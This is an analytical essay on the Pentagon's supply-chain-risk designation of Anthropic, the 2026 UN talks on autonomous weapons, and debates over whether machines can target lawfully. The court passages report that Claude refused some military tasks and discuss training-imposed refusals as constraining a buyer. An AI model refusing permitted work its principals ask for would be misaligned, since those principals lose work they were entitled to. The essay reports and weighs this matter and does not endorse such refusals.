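| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | Unlawful | Harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

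Judge Rita Lin, in California, relied heavily on the fact that Anthropic cannot alter a model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it once the model has been delivered. The limits on use were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. The government dropped its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin did not believe that officials really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael wrote to Amodei about a contract, "I think we are very close here."

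The judge concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, so her ruling did not give Anthropic a right to the department's business.

The appeals court had signalled a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

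Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September. The law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read this to mean that a supplier can manipulate a product simply by controlling how it works, whatever its motives, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company does nothing more to the model. The majority also pointed to updates Anthropic might supply and tasks Claude had refused, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved those refusals.

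Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make important operations fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the law's definition covers Anthropic.

Different wording in the two laws explains much of this split, and Katsas distinguished Lin's reading of the statute in her case without rejecting it. The wording does not explain why the judges disagreed about motive on largely the same record. Lin saw the government as punishing a critic, while Katsas saw it as a buyer reacting to a refused contract term. The public posts of 27 February offer support for both views, since Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics together with its terms of service.

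The majority's worry about training is serious, but the term Anthropic refused would not have resolved it. A contract governs what the Pentagon may ask Claude to do, but Claude's response also depends on its training. Even if Anthropic had agreed to "all lawful uses", the Pentagon could still have received a model that refused some tasks. The same could happen with any other supplier, since they all train their models. The government's best reply is that a company opposed to a use has less reason to remove such refusals through training.

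Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had extended a law against hostile foreigners so that it could apply to every contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

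Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under the second law. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exclusions in the court record, and he may have been describing terms that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

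### Whether a supplier or a government should decide

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the Pentagon's position on democratic grounds. It argues that decisions about the conduct of war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. A commander who used software from five companies might also have to follow five moral codes, and the next company to set a limit could have worse reasons. It might refuse to let its software help defend a country because it has no customers there.

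This argument shows that a company should not command troops, but Anthropic never claimed to do so. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help move its work to another supplier. When a firm declines to sell a product for one purpose, the government can still buy from someone else, and Hegseth said he had plenty of choice. The democratic argument is stronger if a supplier has no rival, or if it withdraws its product after soldiers have come to depend on it. A contract could address the second danger with a notice period. Neither danger justifies Hegseth's attempt to bar contractors from using Claude in non-military work.

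Suppliers also know things that buyers do not. An engine maker states the temperature above which its engine may fail, and this is not seen as an attempt to control the air force. Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was also partly about reliability. But a limit based on reliability should lapse once the product is reliable, and the buyer should be able to test that for itself. The Pentagon already evaluates each new Claude model before using it. A limit based on values would not lapse, and a company that sets one is asking others to accept its moral judgement rather than its expertise.

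The weakest part of the Pentagon's case is the word "lawful". Congress has not forbidden autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" leaves the matter to the law of war and to a directive that the secretary can waive or rewrite. The officials who claimed democratic authority had approved a targeting doctrine without publishing it. Anthropic's terms partly filled the gap left by Congress. If Congress passed something like the Senate committee's rules, a supplier would have much less reason to write its own rules, and the Pentagon could fairly ask it to accept what Congress had decided.

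It is unclear how much protection Anthropic's terms provided. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The terms excluded autonomous warfare, but Claude still helped to propose and rank hundreds of targets in Iran, which was allowed because people approved the strikes. Other companies were also ready to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

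One company's refusal therefore does little to stop an armed force that has several suppliers, just as one state's restraint does little to stop its rivals. But the refusal did force the Pentagon to argue in public and in court about who sets the limits on these weapons, whereas navies adopted automatic guns without a comparable public dispute.

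## The treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons

A treaty could restrain rival armed forces at the same time, which neither a Pentagon directive nor a supplier's contract can do. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and in 2026 they got further than ever before. In September the convention's 128 members accepted a common text on what these weapons are and how the law applies to them, after the United States and Russia had pressed for cuts to the draft. In November the members set a 2028 deadline for developing an instrument but left open whether it will be binding.

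### How one government can hold up 127 others

The CCW is mainly a framework for separate agreements, called protocols, that each deal with one kind of weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) mentions those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members add a protocol by consensus, meaning that nobody formally objects. They apply the same rule to smaller decisions, such as what a group of experts may discuss.

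Deciding by consensus keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, since none of them can be outvoted. It also gives the most bargaining power to whichever government is happiest with no agreement, because the others have to keep cutting the text until that government stops objecting.

States do not have to join a protocol they allow to pass, but they can still have reason to fight over its text if they expect judges, allies and critics to treat it as the standard for everyone. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day of the September talks, Türkiye's delegate said the country did not want its acceptance of the text to count as an admission that the text reflects customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed.

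### From 2013 to 2025

CCW members decided in 2013 to take up the subject. They held meetings of experts each year from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the GGE on LAWS, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At a session in August 2018, the United States and Russia objected to a statement that human rights law should guide the work, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 members told it to formulate the elements of a possible instrument, by consensus and without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected proposals in a "rolling text", and in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons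 digs into details* (2025). Two months later, members cut their annual meeting from the planned three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

### What the group kept and what it cut

The GGE on LAWS met for ten days in 2026, five in March and five from 31 August. The table compares its draft of 18 December 2025 with the text its members adopted on the night of 4 September. The last column is based on delegates' and campaigners' accounts of the final text.

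| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Kept, and based on what a weapon is capable of |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No clear prohibition |
| Making, buying or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Absent |
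| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Absent |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Absent |
| Legal review after modification | Included | Absent |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability | Not mentioned, but in the draft by June 2026 | Absent |
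| Bias | Measures to reduce it | Kept |
| Responsibility | Cannot be transferred to machines | Kept |

The chair made some of these cuts himself. On 3 September, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained why he had removed the paragraph on making and acquiring weapons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, he said, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package.

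More deletions followed anyway. On 4 September, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters. Four days later, Norway listed human authorisation of changes to those parameters among the missing provisions, so negotiators probably removed that provision during the final evening.

The wording on the human role had been in dispute for longer. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, while Austria and Belgium preferred the stronger word "meaningful". The adopted phrase drops "context-appropriate" without adding "meaningful". Italy's delegate said that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly. If so, an officer who only sets a weapon's limits beforehand could satisfy the text.

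States that wanted a broad definition did better. The chair put on record that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape the definition by calling an armed drone a reconnaissance aircraft. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked out, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. On that reading, a drone sent to attack any truck in a valley is covered, but one sent against a particular convoy that an officer has identified may not be.

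### Whether Washington and Moscow removed human checks on targets

On 26 September the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had forced out several safeguards. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* lists the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The newspaper relied on documents and on three people familiar with the talks, who described nearly 15 hours of revision on the last day, with the cameras off and campaigners out of the room. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number from many other countries.

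Other evidence confirms the report that wording on predictability, reliability and traceability was removed. Ireland told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that the chair's June text had recognised the need for all three, but that this was lost in the final deliberations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records similar complaints from Norway, Mexico, Brazil and Cuba in the same session. Armenia had praised the safeguards on reliability in the draft of 3 September, so negotiators must have cut them within the next two days. Brazil also said that every earlier version had contained this language, but the December draft had not.

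None of these governments publicly named those responsible, and Austria mentioned only "a few delegations". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States, and indicates that they were not alone. It is safe to say that both countries pressed for the cuts, but harder to say who insisted on each one.

The claim about human review of targets is much less certain, because only the Post reported it. The governments that listed the lost provisions on 8 September did not mention such a requirement, although it would have been more important than most of those they listed. The December draft did not contain one either. Its closest provision asked that a person assess the legal obligations raised by a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. One of the Post's sources may have been describing the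 lost rule on changes to mission and target parameters.

It is also possible that a narrower clause entered the draft later. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which summarises the same report, refers to checks on "certain military targets". A duty to check every target would have been strange in a text that defines the weapons by their ability to attack without human intervention. It would have amounted to a ban on using them autonomously, which the United States and Russia had never been close to accepting.

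### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted the conference to order negotiations on a protocol and allow one year for them. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press.

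Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, diplomats said in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The final talks ran past four in the morning on 21 November. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate".

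The group of experts now has two years to do so and to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open, according to Anews. She also acknowledged that it fell short of what Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted, a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

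The new task goes further than the old one because the group must now produce an instrument rather than a list of its possible elements. But the members have postponed their main disagreement. The consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so any government that objected to "negotiate" can object to "binding" then. By that time, armed forces will have spent two more years buying and using these weapons.

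### Why governments disagree

By September, 76 states had called for negotiations, 70 of them CCW members, and by November around 100 supported binding rules. Austria fears that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand argues that a treaty would give everyone the same obligations and last longer than a declaration. Amnesty International wants negotiations to begin before the weapons become entrenched in military practice, and Hughes's theory of momentum would support that timing.

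Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In its view, existing law applies in full, and autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from attacks. It accepts that human control matters but thinks each state should decide what form that control takes, which would leave little for a treaty to settle.

ThePrint reported in March that the United States also considers existing law sufficient. In September its delegates called their remaining concerns technical, saying that the text had to state legal rules accurately and that countries belong to different treaties. Afterwards they asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Some of this is sensible, since the group had not agreed on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. But the safeguards that the American delegation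 helped to remove were attempts to settle such questions.

Israel said less in public. It stressed that the September text does not prejudge what kind of instrument might follow, and it wants discussions to stay in the CCW. These three governments received most of the blame for the outcome in November, but others have reservations too. Türkiye said that the group's work should never become the basis for a binding instrument. India wants to avoid stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. Under a consensus rule, reluctant governments can let others object, so it is hard to tell how many would vote against a treaty.

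The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its main reason is that users have difficulty predicting and limiting the weapons' effects, which the law requires them to do. It complained that the September text mostly repeats general legal principles without giving developers and soldiers specific guidance. Its delegate also argued that the group had fulfilled its old mandate and that all it had left to do was negotiate.

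The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so the result there is very different. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with the support of 163 states, according to the ICRC. Only about 100 states wanted binding rules in Geneva, and the gap is partly because an "instrument" need not be binding. In December 2025 the full Assembly had passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. But Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and governments that lose a vote in New York can still block a text in Geneva.

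Lawyers for particular governments deleted the word "reliable" one night because of their instructions, not because of anything about sensors or software. Different instructions would have produced a different text. Brazil's ambassador complained in November that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and from his position it is. He can't change Russian or American policy, so his government can't stop the weapons from spreading, much as if the determinists were right. But the slow pace of diplomacy is also partly a choice, since the group held only 30 days of formal meetings in three years.

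### Negotiating without the major producers

Panama suggested that supporters of a treaty could instead use Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of members can call for a conference on a new protocol. The 70 members that favour negotiations are already a majority of the 128. But the article requires such a conference to adopt a protocol the same way the convention was adopted, by consensus, so opponents would probably claim a veto there too.

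The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote when states fail to reach consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. Willing states could also negotiate on their own, as they did for landmines and, in 2008, for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area.

In September, Singapore made the main argument against negotiating a treaty without the states that produce these weapons. It considers a binding treaty the ideal, but thinks a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants a mandate to negotiate, warned that moving the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could deepen the divisions between states. A treaty without the producers might also give them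 a reason to stop bargaining in the CCW, where they have at least accepted a common definition.

The ban on cluster munitions offers evidence for both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but the last American manufacturer stopped making the weapons in 2016, partly because the political climate had turned against them. Yet in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine, and Russia and Ukraine have both used them in the war. The treaty seems to have affected industry in a non-member country in peacetime, but it did not stop governments from supplying and using the weapons in wartime.

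A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce because software is easy to hide. It would also be a much greater sacrifice for some members than for others. According to LB.ua, Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. If Ukraine joined a treaty that Russia rejected, it would be accepting limits that its invader had not, while Ireland or New Zealand would give up very little by joining.

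The case for going ahead with a treaty is that most states, like New Zealand and unlike Ukraine, are not fighting a war for survival. About 100 countries could agree not to buy or use weapons that choose human targets, which would reduce the market and give their own officers a clear rule. The efforts of Türkiye, Russia and the United States over a non-binding text suggest that they expect written standards to have some influence even on states that reject them. That influence would probably be weakest in a war for survival, so the treaty would be more useful for keeping these weapons out of armies that do not yet depend on them than for removing them from armies that do.

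## Whether machines could judge well enough

Russia argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from attacks. The argument suits a government that wants no new restrictions, but several academics have made it more carefully. If they are right, a ban would lead to some civilian deaths, and anyone who wants people to keep the final say over killing has to explain why keeping it is worth those deaths.

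### Robots without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, predicted in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots would one day behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it cannot clearly identify a target. It feels no fear or anger. It does not have to dismiss evidence that contradicts its expectations, as the crew of the *Vincennes* seem to have done. It can carry better sensors and combine more information before it fires. Arkin also hoped that a robot working beside soldiers would report any crimes it recorded, and that its presence might deter some.

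Much of his evidence is about soldiers. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq, in which about 10% admitted to mistreating civilians by needlessly damaging their property or by hitting or kicking them. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% agreed that troops should treat them all as insurgents. Very angry troops were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to have mistreated someone.

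These figures are a good reason not to idealise soldiers, but they have little bearing on targeting. A drone that attacks trucks does not replace the soldier who kicks a man during a house search. Several of the advantages Arkin describes also don't require giving a machine the final judgement. Better sensors would help an officer who still makes the decision, and a camera can record abuses without being mounted on a weapon. A pilot who steers a drone from a bunker has little need to shoot first to save himself. But he may still be angry or tired, or jamming may cut him off from the drone, and in those cases Arkin's argument does favour removing the person.

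In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin proposed a component he called an ethical governor. Engineers would write the law of war and the rules of engagement as constraints. The governor would allow an attack only if no constraint forbade it and at least one, such as an order to destroy a certain kind of target, required it. Arkin called these first steps very preliminary and thought it "too early to tell" whether they would succeed. Nobody had yet put the law into a form a machine could reason with, or written software that could tell fighters from civilians well enough. The summary of an essay by Arkin (2014) still treats it as an open question whether robots can follow the law as well as soldiers do.

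### A comparison with real soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of these weapons compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that nobody is like this, least of all under fire. Critics also value the soldier who spares someone out of compassion. Heller replies that the law does not require compassion, that anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion can itself turn out badly, since a fighter who is spared may go on to kill others.

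In 2023 Heller thought it "only a matter of time" before machines obeyed the law better than soldiers. He put his position more modestly two years later, when the Harvard National Security Journal published a symposium on his article. His reply to his critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), contains most of this argument:

1. Until people stop fighting wars, they should fight them in whatever way causes the fewest civilian deaths and the least unnecessary suffering among soldiers.
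2. Obeying the law of war is the best available way to do that.
3. In some kinds of combat, an autonomous weapon will be able to obey the law at least as well as the soldiers it replaces.
4. Using it there will not make the war worse in some other way, for instance by multiplying attacks.
5. So armed forces may use it in those kinds of combat.

Heller does not state the fourth premise, but his conclusion does not follow without it.

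Heller's argument depends on how well machines perform. He expects them to do better than soldiers fairly soon in the air and at sea, but thinks they may take decades to do so in close urban fighting, and may never manage it. He says the state that wants to use a weapon must show that it meets the standard, and he promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines never do. One could therefore accept his argument and still oppose most uses of autonomous weapons against people today. He also wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", so that people would exercise judgement when they approve a weapon rather than when it attacks. Since the Pentagon can approve such weapons without publishing its reasons, outsiders might never learn whether it had met Heller's burden of proof.

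Heller admits that his second premise is not self-evident, since the law of war authorises much violence. Linda Eggert argues in *Handle With Care* (2023) that even perfect compliance with the law can involve wrongful killing on a massive scale. In another passage, which Heller quotes, she says that machines do not struggle to do the right thing in the way that might justify a legal permission to do wrong. If the law is lenient partly because soldiers are frightened and exhausted, Arkin's fearless robot ought to meet a higher standard.

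The law also forbids attacks with any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that a very unreliable or unpredictable weapon may fail this test, and using it would then be unlawful even if the soldiers it replaced performed worse.

### How well machines and soldiers perform

A fair test would compare people and machines on the same kinds of target, in the same conditions and under the same rules, with independent investigators counting the mistakes. Heller and his critics have no such test to draw on. Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), objects that there are no good statistics on human errors in targeting. Heller answers that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and that armies know how often their soldiers hit what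 they shoot at. This evidence shows that people make many mistakes, but not that any particular weapon would make fewer.

Renic and Schwarz, who take the other side of the debate in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), cite research that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties the United States caused in Afghanistan to human misidentification. This supports Heller's low opinion of human judgement, but it also limits what better recognition could achieve. Even a machine that never misidentified anyone would have prevented only about half of those casualties. The others presumably happened because civilians were near a correctly identified target.

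The evidence about machines is worse. Heller's 2023 article cited one company's claim of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects and another's claim that its detector could identify weapons with nearly 95% certainty. Schwarz and Renic traced the second claim to a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed guns in places such as shopping malls. Even if the number is right, it would be alarming in a war. If ten people in a crowd of 1,000 are armed and the detector is right 95% of the time about both armed and unarmed people, it will flag nine or ten armed people and about 50 unarmed ones. Heller conceded in his reply that companies' claims deserve suspicion and that machines may not yet be better than people at recognising things.

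Figures from soldiers who use such software are less favorable. In 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Maven has changed a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its current accuracy.

Experience in combat does not settle the question either. Aegis was right about the Iranian airliner, but Patriot was wrong about the British jet. The hit rates from Ukraine do not show whether the targets were lawful, and the software that Airwars studied in Somalia advised people rather than replacing them. The armed forces seldom release the records that would allow a proper comparison.

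Schwarz and Renic doubt that testing can fill the gap, because engineers often train these systems on small, artificial or unsuitable datasets, and slightly different conditions can cause them to make errors. Heller replies that armies can't train soldiers for everything either, and that no exercise can reproduce a real fear of death. A machine can practise day and night, and it has no fear. He is right that both kinds of training are imperfect, but soldiers make different mistakes from one another, whereas a thousand drones with the same software will all mistake the same kind of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher until somebody notices. A single update may then correct every drone, which no army can do with its soldiers. A state trying to meet Heller's standard would therefore have to show how quickly it finds and corrects errors, as well as how many its weapon makes on average.

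### Rules, examples and reasons

Arkin's governor works only if engineers can write down moral limits. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, argues that they cannot, because no list of rules captures moral judgement. A good judge needs abilities such as imagining moral situations, noticing which facts matter morally, and revising principles in the light of cases. The three philosophers thought that a machine could not have these abilities even in principle. Strawser does support some military technology, and has argued that armed forces have a duty to fight remotely whenever they can, to spare their own soldiers unnecessary risk.

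Software that learns weakens this argument. Engineers train a neural network by showing it many examples that people have labelled and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes the rule it follows, and often nobody could. So even if moral judgement cannot be written as rules, a machine might still learn to imitate it from examples. If a trained network counts as a very long list of rules, then it is not obvious that such a list must fail to capture moral judgement.

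Learning from examples has its own practical problems. The network copies the verdicts of whoever labelled the examples, and officers disagree about hard cases. Unusual cases, where judgement matters most, have the fewest examples. A network can also match the labels for a bad reason. If most of the trucks near trees in the training pictures happened to be military, for instance, it may classify a truck as military because it is near trees.

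Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argued that even if a machine made exactly the choices the best soldier would, it could not make them for the right reasons. They imagined a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's race. He attacks only lawful targets, so the results are no worse than another soldier's, but something still seems wrong with sending him. A machine has no hatred, but it has no good motives either. It may hold its fire when a child appears, but not out of concern for the child. More training data cannot answer this objection, because it would improve only the machine's behavior.

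Heller thinks such critics should look instead at the reasons of the people who chose what the machine would attack, because the machine itself decides nothing. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had already argued against this view, insisting that such a weapon is not inert and that its purpose is to decide who lives and dies. But in 2020 Purves and Jenkins, writing with Michael Skerker, questioned whether a weapon that was not a full moral agent could sever the relationship between its target and the person who deploys it.

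Heller adds that armed forces have long attacked people without choosing them individually. A Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, attacks any submarine within its range, and troops fire on a suspected position to find out whether anyone is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that weapons using AI will choose targets from a much broader set of characteristics, and that a soldier who fires into a treeline at least understands what it means to kill someone. The torpedo comparison is reasonable for a drone over empty sea, but over a town, the officer's reasons for launching the weapon cover much less of what it might do.

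Purves, Jenkins and Strawser described acting without the right reasons as one moral defect in a machine's decisions, so better results could outweigh it. Soldiers also often kill out of fear or because someone ordered them to, and armies do not withdraw them for that. The objection seems strong enough to favour using a soldier when a machine would produce about the same results, but a family living near the target would probably prefer whichever was less likely to kill them.

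### Killing as a routine

Neil Renic, who lectures in ethics at the University of New South Wales, and Elke Schwarz argue that machines could make the results worse. Arkin worries mainly about soldiers who lose control, but Renic and Schwarz point out that some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised. They fear that machines will prevent crimes of passion while making calm, organised killing easier.

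The psychologist Herbert Kelman described three conditions under which people lose their usual inhibitions against violence. The first is authorisation, in which people stop feeling responsible because a superior has approved the act. Research on automation bias suggests that software may have the same effect when it seems neutral and cleverer than its users. The second is routinisation, which divides the work into small technical tasks, so that nobody reaches a point where they would ask whether the killing is right. The third is dehumanisation, which bears on the dignity of the people targeted.

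In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which gave their troops a reason to count anyone they killed as an enemy. The American drone programme at first targeted people whom officials described as confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but the standards for choosing targets slipped as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become "too easy" and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone involved that this was not target practice.

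People chose the targets in both cases, so the cases are better evidence about institutions than about autonomous weapons. Renic and Schwarz accept that the problem is older than the technology but argue that the technology will make it worse. Their argument is plausible but rests on analogy. Obama's reforms are also evidence that a president can notice the slide and resist it.

Their history exposes a weakness in Arkin's argument. He lists motives for killing civilians, including revenge, profit and military usefulness, and says such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But a machine without these motives could still kill civilians for a commander who has them. A soldier may refuse a criminal order or deliberately miss, whereas a robot would refuse only if someone had built in a governor that the commander could not switch off. Arkin cites an American study of the Second World War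 in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at the enemy during an engagement, though 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned that study, but if it is even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill. Arkin treats this reluctance as a military failing, while Renic and Schwarz would want to preserve it.

In the 2025 symposium, Schwarz and Renic argued that one should judge a system by what it does rather than by what its makers promise. Their example was Maven, whose users might sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. They called the belief that machines will outperform people morally "an article of faith". Heller replied that their faith in people was no better founded, and that they had never explained how a human decision before each killing would restrain a war. He also complained that they sometimes refuse to compare people with machines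 and sometimes predict that the machines will lose. This is a good objection, because evidence could change their minds only about the prediction. But Heller himself predicts that machines will do better one day, and because he gives no date, no failure so far can refute his prediction.

Bo argued that the contest between people and machines is artificial, since most armed forces are combining the two. Heller answered that people should be in the loop only if the weapon cannot be trusted, because an officer who overrules a correct machine also does harm. But the officer rarely knows in advance whether the machine is correct, and finding out requires evidence that the debate lacks.

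### More accurate strikes, and more of them

Heller's standard compares how well a machine and a soldier obey the law. But civilians are affected by the total number of mistakes, which also depends on how often an army attacks. A strike is "wrongful" here if it hits someone or something the law protects, or does excessive harm to civilians.

| | People select targets | Machine, same number of strikes | Machine, ten times as many |
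|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that are wrongful | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrongful strikes | 10 | 5 | 50 |

In both of the last two columns, the machine halves the error rate. Wrongful strikes fall by half if the army attacks as often as before, but increase fivefold if it attacks ten times as often. At this error rate, the number of wrongful strikes rises once the army more than doubles its attacks. If it attacks ten times as often, the error rate would have to fall below 1% to leave civilians better off.

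Heller's fourth premise assumes this won't happen, but armed forces have given little reason to believe that. In Iran, the American military used faster targeting to strike more targets. That was a choice, since a commander with more accurate software could keep the number of strikes the same.

The example can also be unfair to machines, because the extra 900 strikes may replace something deadlier. If each wrongful strike kills four civilians, the people in the first column kill 40 and the machine in the last column kills 200. But if the army would otherwise have shelled the same positions with artillery and killed another 300 civilians, the total without the machine would have been 340, so the machine saved 140 lives. A small drone that hits the wrong car may also kill far fewer people than a large bomb that hits the wrong building, so counting strikes can hide an improvement. And if more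 strikes ended the war sooner, they might save lives that the table leaves out.

Other omissions favour the machine. An army usually attacks its clearest targets first, so the error rate may rise as it works down the list. If 5% of the first 100 strikes are wrongful and 8% of the other 900 are, the total is 77 wrongful strikes, rather than the 50 expected at a constant 5%. Better weapons may also lead to more wars. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, because a democratic government will find it easier to start a war in which few of its soldiers die. He thinks critics understate the objection, since fewer civilian deaths would make starting a war politically easier still. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. That is true, but an effect shared by most weapons can still increase the total harm.

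### Estimating deaths and deciding how many to accept

Schwarz and Renic accuse Heller of reducing the law to tasks that suit machines. Heller answers that the law already has a "machine logic". It classifies people as combatant or civilian, fighting or surrendering, and usually by what anyone can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he privately intends, and a man who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag.

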